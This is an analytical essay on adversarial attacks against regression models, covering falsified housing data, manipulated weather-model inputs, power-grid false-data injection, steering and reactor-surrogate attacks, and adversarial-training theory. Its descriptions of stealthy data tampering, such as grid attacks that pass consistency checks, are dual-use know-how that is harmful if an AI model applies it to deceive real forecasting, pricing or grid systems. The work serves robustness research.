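The choice is usually easier with atoms. Chemists train regressors to predict a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, as a fast substitute for a quantum-mechanical calculation. In a simulation, the coordinates define the molecule, so changing them changes the molecule and its energy. The slope of the energy also gives the forces on the atoms. If moving one atom by 0.01 ångström raises the energy by 0.02 electronvolts, a force of about 2 electronvolts per ångström is pushing it back. A model that kept the original energy throughout the perturbation set would predict no force. The fixed-target error becomes relevant only if the coordinates are incorrect measurements of a real crystal.

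### False details about houses and wine

*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) studies people who give a pricing model false data. In its example, two houses are identical except that one is 1 km from a train station and the other 4 km. The nearer house is worth £500,000 and the farther one considerably less, so the owner of the farther house understates the distance. Since October 2025, a rule from the US housing regulator FHFA has required mortgage lenders that use automated valuations to protect those valuations against data manipulation.

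Benfield and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the surveyor moves first. The surveyor chooses the weights w of a linear model, and the sellers then change their records x to bring the output w·x as close as possible to a price above the true one. Each altered record must stay similar to the original, because a house that is suddenly next door to the station would arouse suspicion. The surveyor anticipates this and minimises

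average squared error on honest records + average squared error on falsified records,

where the error on a falsified record uses the true price of the house. This is a fixed-target error, and it is the right one for a lie.

They tested the method on 4,898 wines with 11 measured properties and a quality score, and on 414 houses with 6 features. They held back a fifth of each data set and falsified a tenth of that part, aiming for outputs two standard deviations above the truth. At its best settings, the method had a lower mean squared error than both ordinary linear regression and an earlier game-based method. It did best when trained with very few falsified records (one wine or two houses). With many more, its advantage over ordinary regression disappeared.

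The evidence for houses is thin because it rests on only about eight of them, a tenth of a fifth of the 414. The objective also gives a single falsified wine as much weight as all the unfalsified wines combined, so the result may depend on which wine was falsified. The test attacks targeted an initial set of weights, but a determined seller would study the finished model.

The experiment also depends on an assumption about how the attacker changes the data. A winemaker who reports a false acidity leaves the wine as it was, but one who really changes the acidity may change the quality too, and the altered row of data looks the same in both cases. For some features, the attacker can only misreport the value. In the housing data, the transaction date and the longitude needed the least change to mislead the model, and an owner can't change a house's longitude.

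### False weather observations

Weather agencies combine readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations with their previous forecast to estimate the state of the atmosphere on a global grid. A forecasting model starts from this estimate, which always contains some error. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) treats the estimate as the sum of the true state, natural error and whatever the attacker adds. The attack does not change the true state, so it does not change the weather that follows.

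Researchers attacked GenCast, Google's AI forecasting model, at 100 populated places on random dates in 2022. For each place, they altered the grid two days ahead to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain. They allowed the total error in the grid to grow by at most 0.25%. Because independent errors combine by their squares, this limit still allows an added error about 7% as large as the natural one.

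At that limit, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 mm. Smaller changes were enough to produce a false extreme event, and these raised the total error by about 0.08% for wind and heat and less than 0.05% for rain. Even a test given the exact natural error would have detected about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

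These figures measure the output change, or how far the forecast moved. GenCast's forecasts two days ahead are fairly accurate, so the fixed-target error must be of similar size, and for past dates anyone can compute it from the actual weather. In another test, Imgrund and colleagues altered the grid from before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the forecast path no longer led to New Orleans. Altering the grid could not change the fact that the storm had struck near the city. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also kept the target fixed when they altered the starting data of another model, FourCastNet, and compared its 24-hour forecast with the true temperature. The GenCast study is limited because the researchers changed the grid directly. A real attacker would have to falsify satellite readings and could not be sure how they would affect the grid.

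Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, treat the same kind of change as something people might do to the air to prevent a flood. They applied the attack of Imgrund and colleagues to 219 episodes of extreme rain, changing only temperature and wind, and it removed 95% of the forecast rain in the target areas. Nearly all of that reduction is error if the changes are false data, but if they are real changes to the air, the forecast might be right, and nobody can check because the altered atmosphere never existed. Ueyama and colleagues therefore judged plausibility instead of error. In some cases the rain vanished without increasing anywhere nearby, which they considered unrealistic. They did not run the altered states through a physics-based model.

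A real change to the air would quickly change the weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the effects of very small changes grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but much more slowly in AI models. AI forecasts can therefore respond too weakly to a small real disturbance, even though they can also respond too strongly to false data. Making a model more stable would help against false data but could worsen its response to real disturbances.

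It is unclear how much of the GenCast result is a fault of GenCast, because a perfect forecasting function would also respond to a false starting state, and Imgrund and colleagues did not measure how strongly a physics-based model would respond to the ones they used. Natural errors about 14 times as large as the attacker's changes usually do little harm to a two-day forecast. This suggests that GenCast is oversensitive, but natural errors, unlike the attacker's changes, are not chosen to do the most harm.

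Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, offer indirect evidence by running the attack in reverse, searching for changes to the starting grid that improve the forecast. The changes cut the ten-day error of the AI model GraphCast by 86% on average. If they had only corrected mistakes in the record, other models should have gained about as much, but the same grids reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. Much of the gain apparently came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults, and attacks may well exploit such faults too. When Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes that helped both models, the gap between the models' error reductions fell from 64% to 10%.

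### Two states with the same record

A false entry can make two houses with different values look identical to the model. In the example of Benfield and colleagues, the house near the station is worth £500,000. Suppose that house is 1 km from the station, and the owner of the other house, which is 4 km away and worth £440,000, also writes "1 km" on the form. The two forms are then identical, so the model must give both houses the same price v. The correct prices are £60,000 apart, so the errors |v − 500,000| and |v − 440,000| add up to at least £60,000, and at least one of them is £30,000 or more. The larger error is smallest when v is £470,000, which makes both errors £30,000.

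This is the minimum that Peng and Yang proved for the fixed-target error, and more training data cannot lower it. It exists because different states can produce the same record. If a new station opens 1 km from the farther house, the form is accurate, £500,000 is correct for both houses, and the minimum no longer applies.

A classifier can often avoid the floor. If the surveyor only had to say whether each house was worth more than £300,000, "yes" would be right for both, whichever one the form described. A classifier has this problem only when the two states have different labels, but a regressor has it whenever the correct numbers differ at all.

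The surveyor can do better on average than in the worst case by estimating how common lies are. If 10% of the forms that look like this one are false in this way, the price with the smallest average squared error is

0.9 × £500,000 + 0.1 × £440,000 = £494,000.

Honest owners then lose £6,000 each and liars gain £54,000, so the root-mean-square error is £18,000. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) takes a similar approach to altered observations, representing the agent's knowledge as a probability for each nearby state that could be the true one. These probabilities depend on the attacker's behaviour, which the training data may not show and which the attacker can change after learning of them.

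Looking for signs of tampering does not always help. Electricity companies estimate the state of a power grid from many meter readings and check whether the readings fit together. Suppose the state is a single number, one meter reads that number and another reads twice that number. A state of 10 gives readings of 10 and 20. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 12, the readings contradict each other. If the attacker changes them to 12 and 24, they match those of a grid whose true state is 12, so any method that is right about that grid will be off by 2 here. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) gives the general form of this attack. If the untampered readings are Hs plus noise, where s is the state and H is a known matrix, the attacker adds Hc for a chosen c. The readings become H(s + c) plus the same noise, so the estimate shifts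 by c and the check does not detect it.

The error floor depends on which inputs the regressor receives and which of them the attacker can change. If the attacker cannot change the second meter, the mismatch between the readings, 12 and 20, reveals the tampering. A surveyor who looks up the distance to the station on a map can give the two houses different prices. Both remedies add information that the attacker does not control and that training on the original forms cannot supply.

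## How attacks on regressors are defined and carried out

Researchers have been attacking regressors for years without agreeing on when an attack has worked. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* noted the lack of a formal definition in 2024 and added that "there are no natural margins in regression tasks". A margin is the distance from an input to the nearest class boundary. Without one, researchers either invent a boundary or report how far the output moved and let readers judge whether the change is too large.

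### Four criteria for success

Reporting the largest deviation within a radius requires no tolerance. The 2024 paper takes this approach, but it uses two of the three definitions. It first requires a model's output change to stay below a limit, then defines the adversarial example as the point with the highest loss against the old target. Its experiments measure this second quantity, the fixed-target error. In one experiment, a network estimated people's ages from photographs, and its typical error rose from about 8.7 years to 10.8 under FGSM and 12.1 under PGD. Readers have to judge whether an increase of two or three years matters.

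Other researchers set a tolerance τ and count an attack as successful if

|f(x') − f(x)| ≥ τ.

One definition counts an attack as successful when it changes the output by more than a threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* uses a threshold of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, for a network that steers a car. The researchers chose that value because training with a higher one took longer and gave images of similar quality, not because of how far a car can safely deviate.

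An attacker may also want to push the output into a chosen range. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, divided steering angles into left, straight and right, with boundaries at 3.75 degrees on either side of zero. They based the boundaries on the distribution of angles in the data and on expert advice. An attack succeeded if a network trained on these three classes predicted the direction the attacker had chosen. The original direction had to remain correct, so this is a fixed-target criterion.

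Some attacks succeed only if they shift the output in a chosen direction. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* requires the output to rise by at least t, a threshold the researchers chose. The paper's opening definition measures the rise from the true value, but its algorithm and success rates measure it from the model's original output. Direction can matter a great deal. Underestimating a driver's drowsiness leaves a tired driver on the road, which is more dangerous than the unnecessary break caused by overestimating it.

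These criteria can give different results for the same attack, as one image from Chernikova and colleagues shows. Their attack changed the predicted angle from 4.25 to 2.25 degrees to the left. The error grew, and the output crossed from "left" into "straight", so the attack succeeds by the range criterion. It also succeeds for an attacker who wants the car to steer 2 degrees further right, but fails for one who wants it to go left. It falls far short of success under the fog paper's 29-degree tolerance.

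### The largest change to first order

Most attacks start from the linear approximation f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ. For a single output, the largest change that a budget of ε allows is then ε times the dual norm of the gradient, as *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* derives. The dual norm is the largest value of ∇f(x) · δ over all changes δ of size 1. With g₁ to gₙ for the entries of the gradient, it gives:

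L∞ budget: ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

L2 budget: ε × √(g₁² + … + gₙ²)

L1 budget: ε × the largest |gᵢ|

The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes. The distracted model from the earlier example, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂, has the gradient (3, 4). With an L∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker moves both inputs by 0.1 and changes the output by 0.7. With the same budget in L2, the attacker moves along the gradient and changes the output by 0.5. In L1, the attacker changes only x₂, which has the steeper slope, by the full 0.1, and the output changes by 0.4.

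A model with several outputs has a gradient for each of them. The Jacobian J is the matrix that collects them, with one row per output and one column per input, and a small change δ moves the outputs by approximately Jδ. Under an L2 budget, the attacker wants the direction that J stretches most. This is the top singular vector of J, and the factor by which J stretches it is the top singular value. Take a model with two inputs and two outputs and the Jacobian

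J = [2 2; 1 −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Raising both inputs equally, by a total L2 distance of 0.1, moves the first output by 0.28 and leaves the second where it was. Raising one input and lowering the other by the same amounts moves only the second output, by 0.14. The first direction is the top singular vector, with a singular value of about 2.83, and no other direction does better. The opposite direction does equally well, because only the size of the output change counts.

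Under an L1 budget, the best attack changes only the input whose column in J is longest, which for a greyscale image means a single pixel. The L∞ case is much harder because the best attack moves every input up or down by the full budget, and the best direction for one input depends on the others, so 100 inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* sorts the inputs by their influence and then chooses each one's direction to add to the output change so far, which is fast but can miss the maximum.

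Storing the Jacobian J can also be impossible. If a network's input and output are both colour images of 680 by 480 pixels, J has nearly a trillion entries. Attackers instead compute the gradient of a single loss, take a small step, and repeat. On a network that colours black-and-white photographs, repeated steps reduced output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error rose more than tenfold. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* also builds its attack from the Jacobian. The attack did more damage than random changes on tables of industrial data, and attackers can restrict it to a chosen subset of the inputs.

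These formulas don't include the true function f*, so they find the largest change in the model's output. For a model that is correct at x, the moved-target error is, to first order, ε times the dual norm of ∇f(x) − ∇f*(x). For the distracted model this difference is (0, 4), which gives an error of 0.4 under an L2 budget, as in the earlier table. An attacker who doesn't know ∇f* cannot maximize this error directly, though some workarounds restrict the attack to directions in which f* stays constant.

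### When the gradient is zero

When the correct answer is unknown, the attacker can put the model's own prediction in its place and try to maximise (f(x') − f(x))². The gradient of this loss with respect to x' is

2 (f(x') − f(x)) ∇f(x').

At the starting point x' = x, the first bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero however steep the model is. The loss is also zero there and cannot be negative, so the original input minimizes it. FGSM takes the sign of the zero gradient and leaves the input unchanged, and PGD started from x never moves. An evaluator who overlooks this would conclude that the model is perfectly robust.

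*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* avoids this by starting from a random point close to x. For the distracted model at (1, 0), a random start at (1, 0.01) gives an output of 3.04 instead of 3. The gradient of the loss there is 2 × 0.04 × (3, 4) = (0.24, 0.32), which points in the same direction as the model's gradient. A start at (1, −0.01) gives an output of 2.96 and sends the attack in the opposite direction. Both directions are equally good for a linear model, but a curved model may allow a larger change in one of them, so an attacker should try several starts.

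The attacker can also drop the square and work with the signed output. The attacker maximises f(x') in one run, minimises it in another, and keeps whichever result is further from f(x). The gradient is then that of the model itself, which is zero only where the model is flat.

When the target y is known, the squared loss has a usable gradient from the start, 2 (f(x) − y) ∇f(x). Its sign depends on the model's existing error. If the output is slightly too high, the first step pushes it higher. This is the right choice to first order, because the attack adds to the error instead of first cancelling it. But if y is a noisy measurement and the model is accurate, the noise may determine the direction of the attack.

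### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attacks so far fix the size of the perturbation and look for the largest change in the output. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack on classifiers fixes the result and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it. The EEG paper adapted it to regression in 2019. For inputs between 0 and 1 and a required rise of t, it works as follows:

1. Write x' = ½ (tanh ω + 1). The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x' stays within its limits whatever the value of ω.
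2. Choose a weight c and adjust ω by gradient descent to minimise ‖x' − x‖₂ + c · max{ f(x) + t − f(x'), 0 }.
3. Of all the points passed on the way at which the output has risen by at least t, keep the one closest to x.
4. If the attack succeeded, lower c, and if it failed, raise it. Then start again from step 2.

The second term penalizes the amount by which the output's rise falls short of t. It equals ct at the starting point, where its gradient is −c∇f(x), so the attack does not stall there as it does with the squared loss. Once the output has risen by t, the penalty is zero and only the distance to x remains to be minimized.

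The weight c determines whether the attack changes the input. In the distracted model, moving a distance r along the gradient adds r to the distance term and reduces the penalty by 5cr. The attack therefore stays at the original input if c is below 0.2, and moves until the output reaches t if c is above 0.2. Raising the output by 0.5 takes a perturbation of 0.5/5 = 0.1. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so the algorithm has to search for c.

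The researchers tested the attack on two data sets of electrical brain activity. One task was to estimate the drowsiness of 15 people in a driving experiment, and the other was to predict how quickly 17 people would react to a signal. For each task, the researchers trained a linear model and a small neural network, and they set t to 0.2. Between 99% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, while random noise of at least comparable size never raised the output by 0.2.

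The near-perfect success rate is weak evidence about the models, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no limit on the size of the perturbation and so should be able to raise almost any output that depends on the input. The size of the perturbation is more informative. It averaged 0.59 for the neural network that estimated drowsiness when trained and tested on the same person. A version of FGSM with many small steps also succeeded in more than 99% of cases, but its perturbations averaged 1.73.

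A shift of 0.2 counted as a successful attack, but this tolerance was also smaller than the models' ordinary errors. Before any attack, a model's root-mean-square error was between 0.21 and 0.24 on a person whose data it had not seen in training.

### Early attacks on steering

Chernikova and colleagues assumed that the attacker had taken over a computer inside the car and could alter the camera image on its way to the steering network. Only the image changes, so the fixed-target error is appropriate. In their regression attack, they minimised

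‖δ‖₂ − c (f(x + δ) − y)²,

where y is the recorded steering angle. This resembles the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the second term has no t at which it stops growing. The balance between the two terms differs from image to image, and so does the size of the perturbation. Across 100 images, the median was 0.05, and a tenth of the images needed more than 0.57.

The attack multiplied the squared error by 2.43 in the median case, by more than 20 for a tenth of the images and by 69 in the worst case. Multiplying the squared error by 69 multiplies the error itself by 8.3, which could mean a change from 0.1 to 0.8 degrees. The largest squared error on any of the 100 images rose from 0.002 to 0.014, or from about 1 degree to 3 degrees. These figures are uncertain, because the paper also shows an attacked image with a squared error of 0.05 and gives the network's mean squared error without an attack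 as 0.03, both above the test's maximum of 0.014. Either the 100 images were unusually easy or the figures are on different scales.

The attack on left, straight and right succeeded on every attempt, but a 100% success rate can hide a very large difference in robustness. An L2 change of 0.82 was enough for one network, while a larger network required 121, which is more than half the distance between an entirely black and an entirely white image of the same size.

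In the fog attack of 2020, researchers trained a second network to turn clear road scenes into foggy ones while changing the steering network's output as much as possible, with no limit on the distance between the clear and foggy images. They argued that people would steer the same way in fog, so the original angle remains correct. The predicted angle differed between this fog and fog made without the attack by an average of 1.09 radians for one steering network and 0.76 for another. Because these are average differences between two foggy images, they don't show how many attacks exceeded the tolerance of 0.5. In the published formula, the tolerance is only an added constant that doesn't affect the gradient, so the attack as written would produce the same fog for any tolerance.

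### Nuclear engineering surrogates

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked networks that replace a slow physics simulation. The simulation calculates how a fluid flows through a heated channel, a type of heat exchanger that engineers have studied for advanced reactors. Each simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, while a network needs about two milliseconds. The networks' 102 inputs are the fluid's velocity and temperature at the inlet and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. They predict the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 places, 15,908 numbers in all. Four network designs, trained on 1,236 simulations, had errors of 1.3% to 1.5% on 310 others.

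The attacker may replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the inputs with any value within one standard deviation of the training average. An attack succeeds if

‖f(x') − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂ > 0.3.

Roy and colleagues measure the output change relative to the size of the original output, with a tolerance of 30% that they chose themselves. Their search method, differential evolution, needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate attacks, each listing which inputs to change and to what values. It combines candidates to make new ones, keeps those that move the output further, and repeats this for up to 150 rounds.

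Attacks that changed one input succeeded in 9% to 25% of cases, depending on the network. Changing three inputs raised the success rate to 94.5% against a design called S-DeepONet, while the rates against the other networks stayed between 13% and 25%. S-DeepONet also had the largest deviation in the study, 62.8%, which required changing more than one input.

The success rate also depends on the search method. In a separate comparison with three inputs, differential evolution succeeded against S-DeepONet in 94% of cases and PGD in only 6%. PGD did better against NOMAD, another design, with ten inputs, succeeding in 82% of cases compared with 66% for differential evolution. Neither method reliably finds the worst case, so the published rates are lower bounds.

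Roy and colleagues consider an intruder who falsifies sensor readings, so the fixed-target error applies. The output change is close to this error because the networks were accurate before the attack. The figures therefore measure how badly false readings could mislead an operator but, as with GenCast, not how much of the error is due to flaws in the network.

The choice of inputs suggests that the attacks may have changed the correct output. When the attacker could change only one input, every successful attack on three of the four designs altered the inlet velocity or temperature. The rules allow the attacker to raise the velocity from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, a 19% increase, and a perfect network would have to predict a different flow at the higher velocity.

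The attacks on S-DeepONet are more likely to have found real errors. Three-input attacks mostly changed the heat at the very end of the channel, where a little extra heat seems unlikely to alter the whole flow by a third. Single-input attacks designed for S-DeepONet exceeded the 30% threshold on the other networks only 2% to 6% of the time. If the true flow had changed that much, the other networks' predictions should have changed too, since those networks were just as accurate on ordinary data.

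These inputs may be easier to notice than Roy and colleagues say. In all the training data, the heat follows a sine curve that falls to zero at both ends of the channel. The lowest value the attacker may enter is about 6,300 watts per square metre, so any change right at an end creates a spike unlike anything in the training data. An operator who compared the readings with the expected curve would notice it.

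The researchers could have measured the moved-target error here, because the true function is a simulation that they could run. Each simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, so simulating 100 of the attacked inputs would have taken 75 to 150 hours, and they had already run 1,546 simulations to build their data set. But they compared the attacked outputs only with the networks' original predictions.

### The same attacks at four tolerances

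Roy and colleagues also report success rates for tolerances other than 30%. Their search maximises the deviation without regard to the tolerance, so the rates show what happens when only the pass mark changes. For attacks on a single input, they are:

| Tolerance | MIMONet | NOMAD | S-DeepONet | POD-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.8% | 54.2% | 51.9% | 71.3% |
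| 30% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 10% threshold, nearly every attack succeeds, and at 40% none does. The ranking of the four networks also changes with the threshold. Attacks on S-DeepONet have the lowest success rate at 20% but the second highest at 30%. A success rate at one threshold can't establish which design is more robust, and a researcher who reported only one threshold could make the same networks look highly vulnerable or safe. The full distribution of deviations would let engineers apply the tolerance their own equipment requires.

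A percentage tolerance also depends on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 20 to 25 °C is 25% in Celsius but 1.7% in kelvins. The pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, a difference of 4%, yet Roy and colleagues report average pressure deviations of 51% to 73% for successful attacks. These figures are plausible only if they refer to pressures rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as the networks use them. An engineer who read them as percentages of the actual pressure would greatly overestimate the danger.

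### What a rise in squared error contains

Many papers avoid a tolerance by reporting how much the mean squared error rises under attack, still measured against the old targets. At an attacked input, this error has two parts:

f(x') − f*(x) = [f(x') − f*(x')] + [f*(x') − f*(x)]

The first bracket is the model's error at the new input, and the second is the distance the correct answer has moved. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For the distracted model at x' = (1.06, 0.08), the model's error is 0.32 and the target has moved by 0.18, so the squared error is

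0.32² + 0.18² + 2 × 0.32 × 0.18 = 0.102 + 0.032 + 0.115 = 0.25 (rounded).

The product is the largest term, and it can't be attributed to the model's error or the target's movement alone. It can also be negative. The reversed model, f = 6 − 3x₁, outputs 2.7 at (1.1, 0), where the correct answer is 3.3. Its error is −0.6 and the target has moved by +0.3, so the product is negative. The model's squared error is 0.36 against the new target but only 0.09 against the old one. The perfect model's squared error against the old target is also 0.09 at that point, all of it from the target's movement.

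How much this matters depends on the data. The 2024 information-bottleneck paper reports the same kind of error figure for photographs of faces and for tables of house prices. An attack doesn't change the correct age for a face, but it may change the correct price for a house, so we can attribute nearly all the extra error to the model only in the case of faces.

A rise in squared error can also reflect the attacker's settings more than the model. In the EEG experiment, the Carlini–Wagner attack raised nearly every output by almost exactly the required 0.2. If a model's errors average zero and every output rises by 0.2, a root-mean-square error of 0.136 becomes

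√(0.136² + 0.2²) = 0.242.

The attack raised the drowsiness network's error from 0.136 to 0.237. The paper's other results for this attack also differ from the formula's predictions by about a tenth or less. The increase in error therefore mostly reflects the value of t the researchers chose.

Roy and colleagues describe their result as a rise in error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. But the 1.5% measures how far the networks' outputs are from the simulation, while the 37% to 63% measures how far the attacked outputs are from the networks' outputs before the attack. They also prove that as a network and its rates of change approach those of the true system, the effect of an attack approaches the true system's sensitivity. They conclude that accurate surrogates are inherently vulnerable. In that limit, however, the network's output moves exactly as far as the correct answer does, and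 its moved-target error is zero.

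## What adversarial training does when the target is held fixed

For a regressor with squared loss, the min-max problem of adversarial training is

minimise over f the average of [ the largest (f(x') − y)² over B(x) ],

where y is still the target recorded for the original input x. As the perfect model in the earlier table showed, a fixed target counts even correct movement of the output as error, and a flatter function has less of it. Training can therefore push a correct model away from the truth, and how far it does so depends on the noise, the number of inputs and the budget.

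### The worst case for a linear model

For a neural network the inner maximum has no formula, but for a linear model it does, and Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive it in a few steps. The model predicts θ·x, where θ is the list of slopes, so its error at the original input is y − θ·x. With a budget of ε, an attack can change the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖ in either direction, where ‖θ‖ is the dual norm of the slopes, as in the earlier formulas for the largest output change. The attacker picks the direction that adds to the existing error, which gives

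worst squared loss = (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)².

Multiplied out, this is

(y − θ·x)² + 2ε‖θ‖·|y − θ·x| + ε²‖θ‖².

The first term is the ordinary squared loss. The other two penalise large slopes, whether or not they are correct. In the distracted model, f = 3x₁ + 4x₂, these terms penalise the correct slope of 3 as well as the incorrect slope of 4.

### A true slope of 3

Take a single input x with a standard normal distribution, a target y = 3x + noise, and a budget of 0.1. The model is f(x) = wx. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the ordinary risk, meaning the average squared error without an attack, is

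E(w) = (w − 3)² + σ².

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give an exact formula for the average worst-case loss when inputs and noise are normally distributed. With one input it reads

fixed-target risk = E(w) + ε²w² + 2√(2/π) · ε|w| · √E(w).

The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

With noise of standard deviation 1, the true slope has a fixed-target risk of 1 + 0.09 + 0.48 = 1.57. The 1 comes from the noise, which no model can predict. The other 0.57 comes entirely from holding the target fixed while the correct answer changes, because this model's output changes exactly as f* does. A slope of about 2.91 minimizes the fixed-target risk, but it lowers that risk by only 0.010, to 1.56, and raises the ordinary risk by 0.008.

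Without noise, the true slope has no ordinary error, so its risk is just the term ε²w² = 0.09, the square of the target movement, 0.3. The risk is still above zero for a flawless model, but now no other slope has a lower risk.

Noise determines whether lowering the slope from 3 by a small amount h reduces the total. The term ε²w² falls by 0.06h with or without noise. With noise, the average absolute error is already 0.80 and hardly changes, so the last term falls by 0.16h as w shrinks. The ordinary risk rises by only h², which is negligible for a small enough h, so the total falls. Without noise, the average absolute error rises from zero to 0.80h. The last term therefore grows by 0.48h, eight times the fall in ε²w², and the total rises. Any noise moves the best slope below 3, but a small amount moves it only slightly.

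With many inputs, another model can have a lower fixed-target risk than the true function, even without noise. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of 100 independent standard normal inputs, and the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1. The correct answer can then move by 10, so the exact model has a fixed-target risk of 100. A model that always outputs 0 has the same risk, because the variance of the target is also 100. By Dohmatob and Scetbon's formula, the best linear model halves every slope and has a risk of about 90. If the attacker can shift each input by more than 0.1, the model that always outputs 0 has a lower risk than the exact model.

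### Ridge and lasso

Statisticians often penalise slopes on purpose, as in ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared L2 norm of the slopes, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso uses the L1 norm instead, which sets some slopes to exactly zero. For an L2 attack the dual norm is the L2 norm, so the term ε²‖θ‖² is a ridge penalty with λ = ε². For an L∞ attack the dual norm is the L1 norm, so the penalty resembles the lasso's but is squared. Ribeiro and Schön point out this similarity and show that the fixed-target risk is between one and two times the sum of the ordinary risk and ε²‖θ‖².

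For L2 attacks, Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that shrinking the true slopes by ridge regression with λ = ε² gives the lowest possible fixed-target risk up to a constant factor. In the example with noise, ridge regression with λ = 0.01 gives a slope of 3/1.01 = 2.97. The exact minimiser, 2.91, requires a λ of about 0.03, because the middle term of the expanded loss adds to the penalty. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies how the slopes change when adversarial training updates them after each new example. If training converges on normally distributed data, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression.

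But the two penalties have different purposes. Ridge regression normally protects against too little data, so a statistician reduces λ as examples accumulate, and the estimated slope approaches 3. In adversarial training, the attack budget determines the penalty, so the slope stays near 2.91 however many examples there are.

### When both kinds of training have the same optimum

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) show that this bias disappears under a condition they call invariance, which is the same requirement as truth proximity: f*(x') = f*(x) for every x' in B(x). If it holds, f* has the lowest possible risk in both ordinary and adversarial training. An attack cannot change the output of f*, so the worst-case loss of f* equals its ordinary loss. Any other model's worst-case loss is at least as large as its own ordinary loss, which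 on average is at least as large as that of f*.

The best classifier is still optimal under an attack as long as the most probable label stays the same. For example, an attack may lower the true probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.6 if "cat" remains the most probable label. The requirement is much stricter for a regressor trained on squared loss, because the expected target has to stay exactly the same.

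If the perturbation sets are intervals or balls around every possible input, only a constant f* can be invariant within all of them. With one input and a budget of 0.1, invariance requires f*(0) = f*(0.1), then f*(0.1) = f*(0.2), and so on along the whole line. Raghunathan and colleagues avoid this in their regression example by leaving gaps between groups of inputs. Inputs occur only at whole numbers and at two points close to each, and f* rounds the input to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase.

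Even with the target held fixed, adversarial training needed more data than ordinary training. Most of the examples lay at the whole numbers, where a straight line fits perfectly. With few examples, ordinary training found roughly that line, while adversarial training produced a staircase that was badly wrong at steps missing from the training data. The gap closed as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training had the lower test error. In a version where all the steps had the same height, so the correct answer was the same everywhere, adversarial training was better at every sample size, because holding the output constant across neighbouring points averages out some of the noise.

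### The error that more data cannot remove

More examples eventually solved the problem on the staircase, but they cannot do so when the target moves. Peng and Yang's 2025 paper makes this precise for the average squared fixed-target error. Leaving out constant factors, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

As in the earlier version of this rate, which covered only β = 1 and was not squared, n is the number of training examples, d the number of inputs and r the attacker's budget. The exponent β describes how smooth f* is. For β up to 1, it means that

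|f*(x') − f*(x)| ≤ C‖x' − x‖^β

for some constant C. At β = 1, the function has a limited rate of change. At β = 2, its slope also has a limited rate of change, and higher values require still more smoothness. The formula is a minimax rate: it gives the error of the best method on the hardest function with that smoothness.

The second term, the ordinary error, goes to zero as n grows, but the first does not contain n. Peng and Yang's proof shows where it comes from by splitting the error into the same two parts as before:

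(fixed-target error)² ≤ 2 (moved-target error)² + 2 (target movement)².

Enough data can make the moved-target error arbitrarily small, but the target movement is the same for every model. This inequality gives only an upper bound on the error. Peng and Yang also prove a matching lower bound, which holds because no model can predict two different targets correctly from the same input.

Smoothness beyond β = 1 does not reduce the first term, since the value of even a straight line, which is perfectly smooth, changes in proportion to r. It does reduce the second term, so the first term starts to dominate with fewer examples. With two inputs and β = 2, the second term is n^(−2/3). For 1,000 examples that is 0.01, the same as the first term, r², for an attack budget of 0.1. For a million examples it is 0.0001, and the first term is a hundred times as large. The constants could shift these figures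 considerably, but they would not change the trend. As a good method gets more data, a larger share of its fixed-target error comes from the movement of the target rather than from mistakes.

Peng and Yang reach this rate by fitting a polynomial to the training points in a window around each location, not by adversarial training. When the attack is strong, they make the window about as wide as r, which blurs any detail in f* finer than the attack. Whether adversarial training also reaches the optimal rate is an open question.

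### Models that fit noisy data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training targets perfectly, including the noise. Statisticians call this interpolation. It need not raise the ordinary error much, because a model can fit a noisy target with a narrow spike and return to a sensible value right next to it. New inputs rarely land on a spike, but an attacker can move them onto one.

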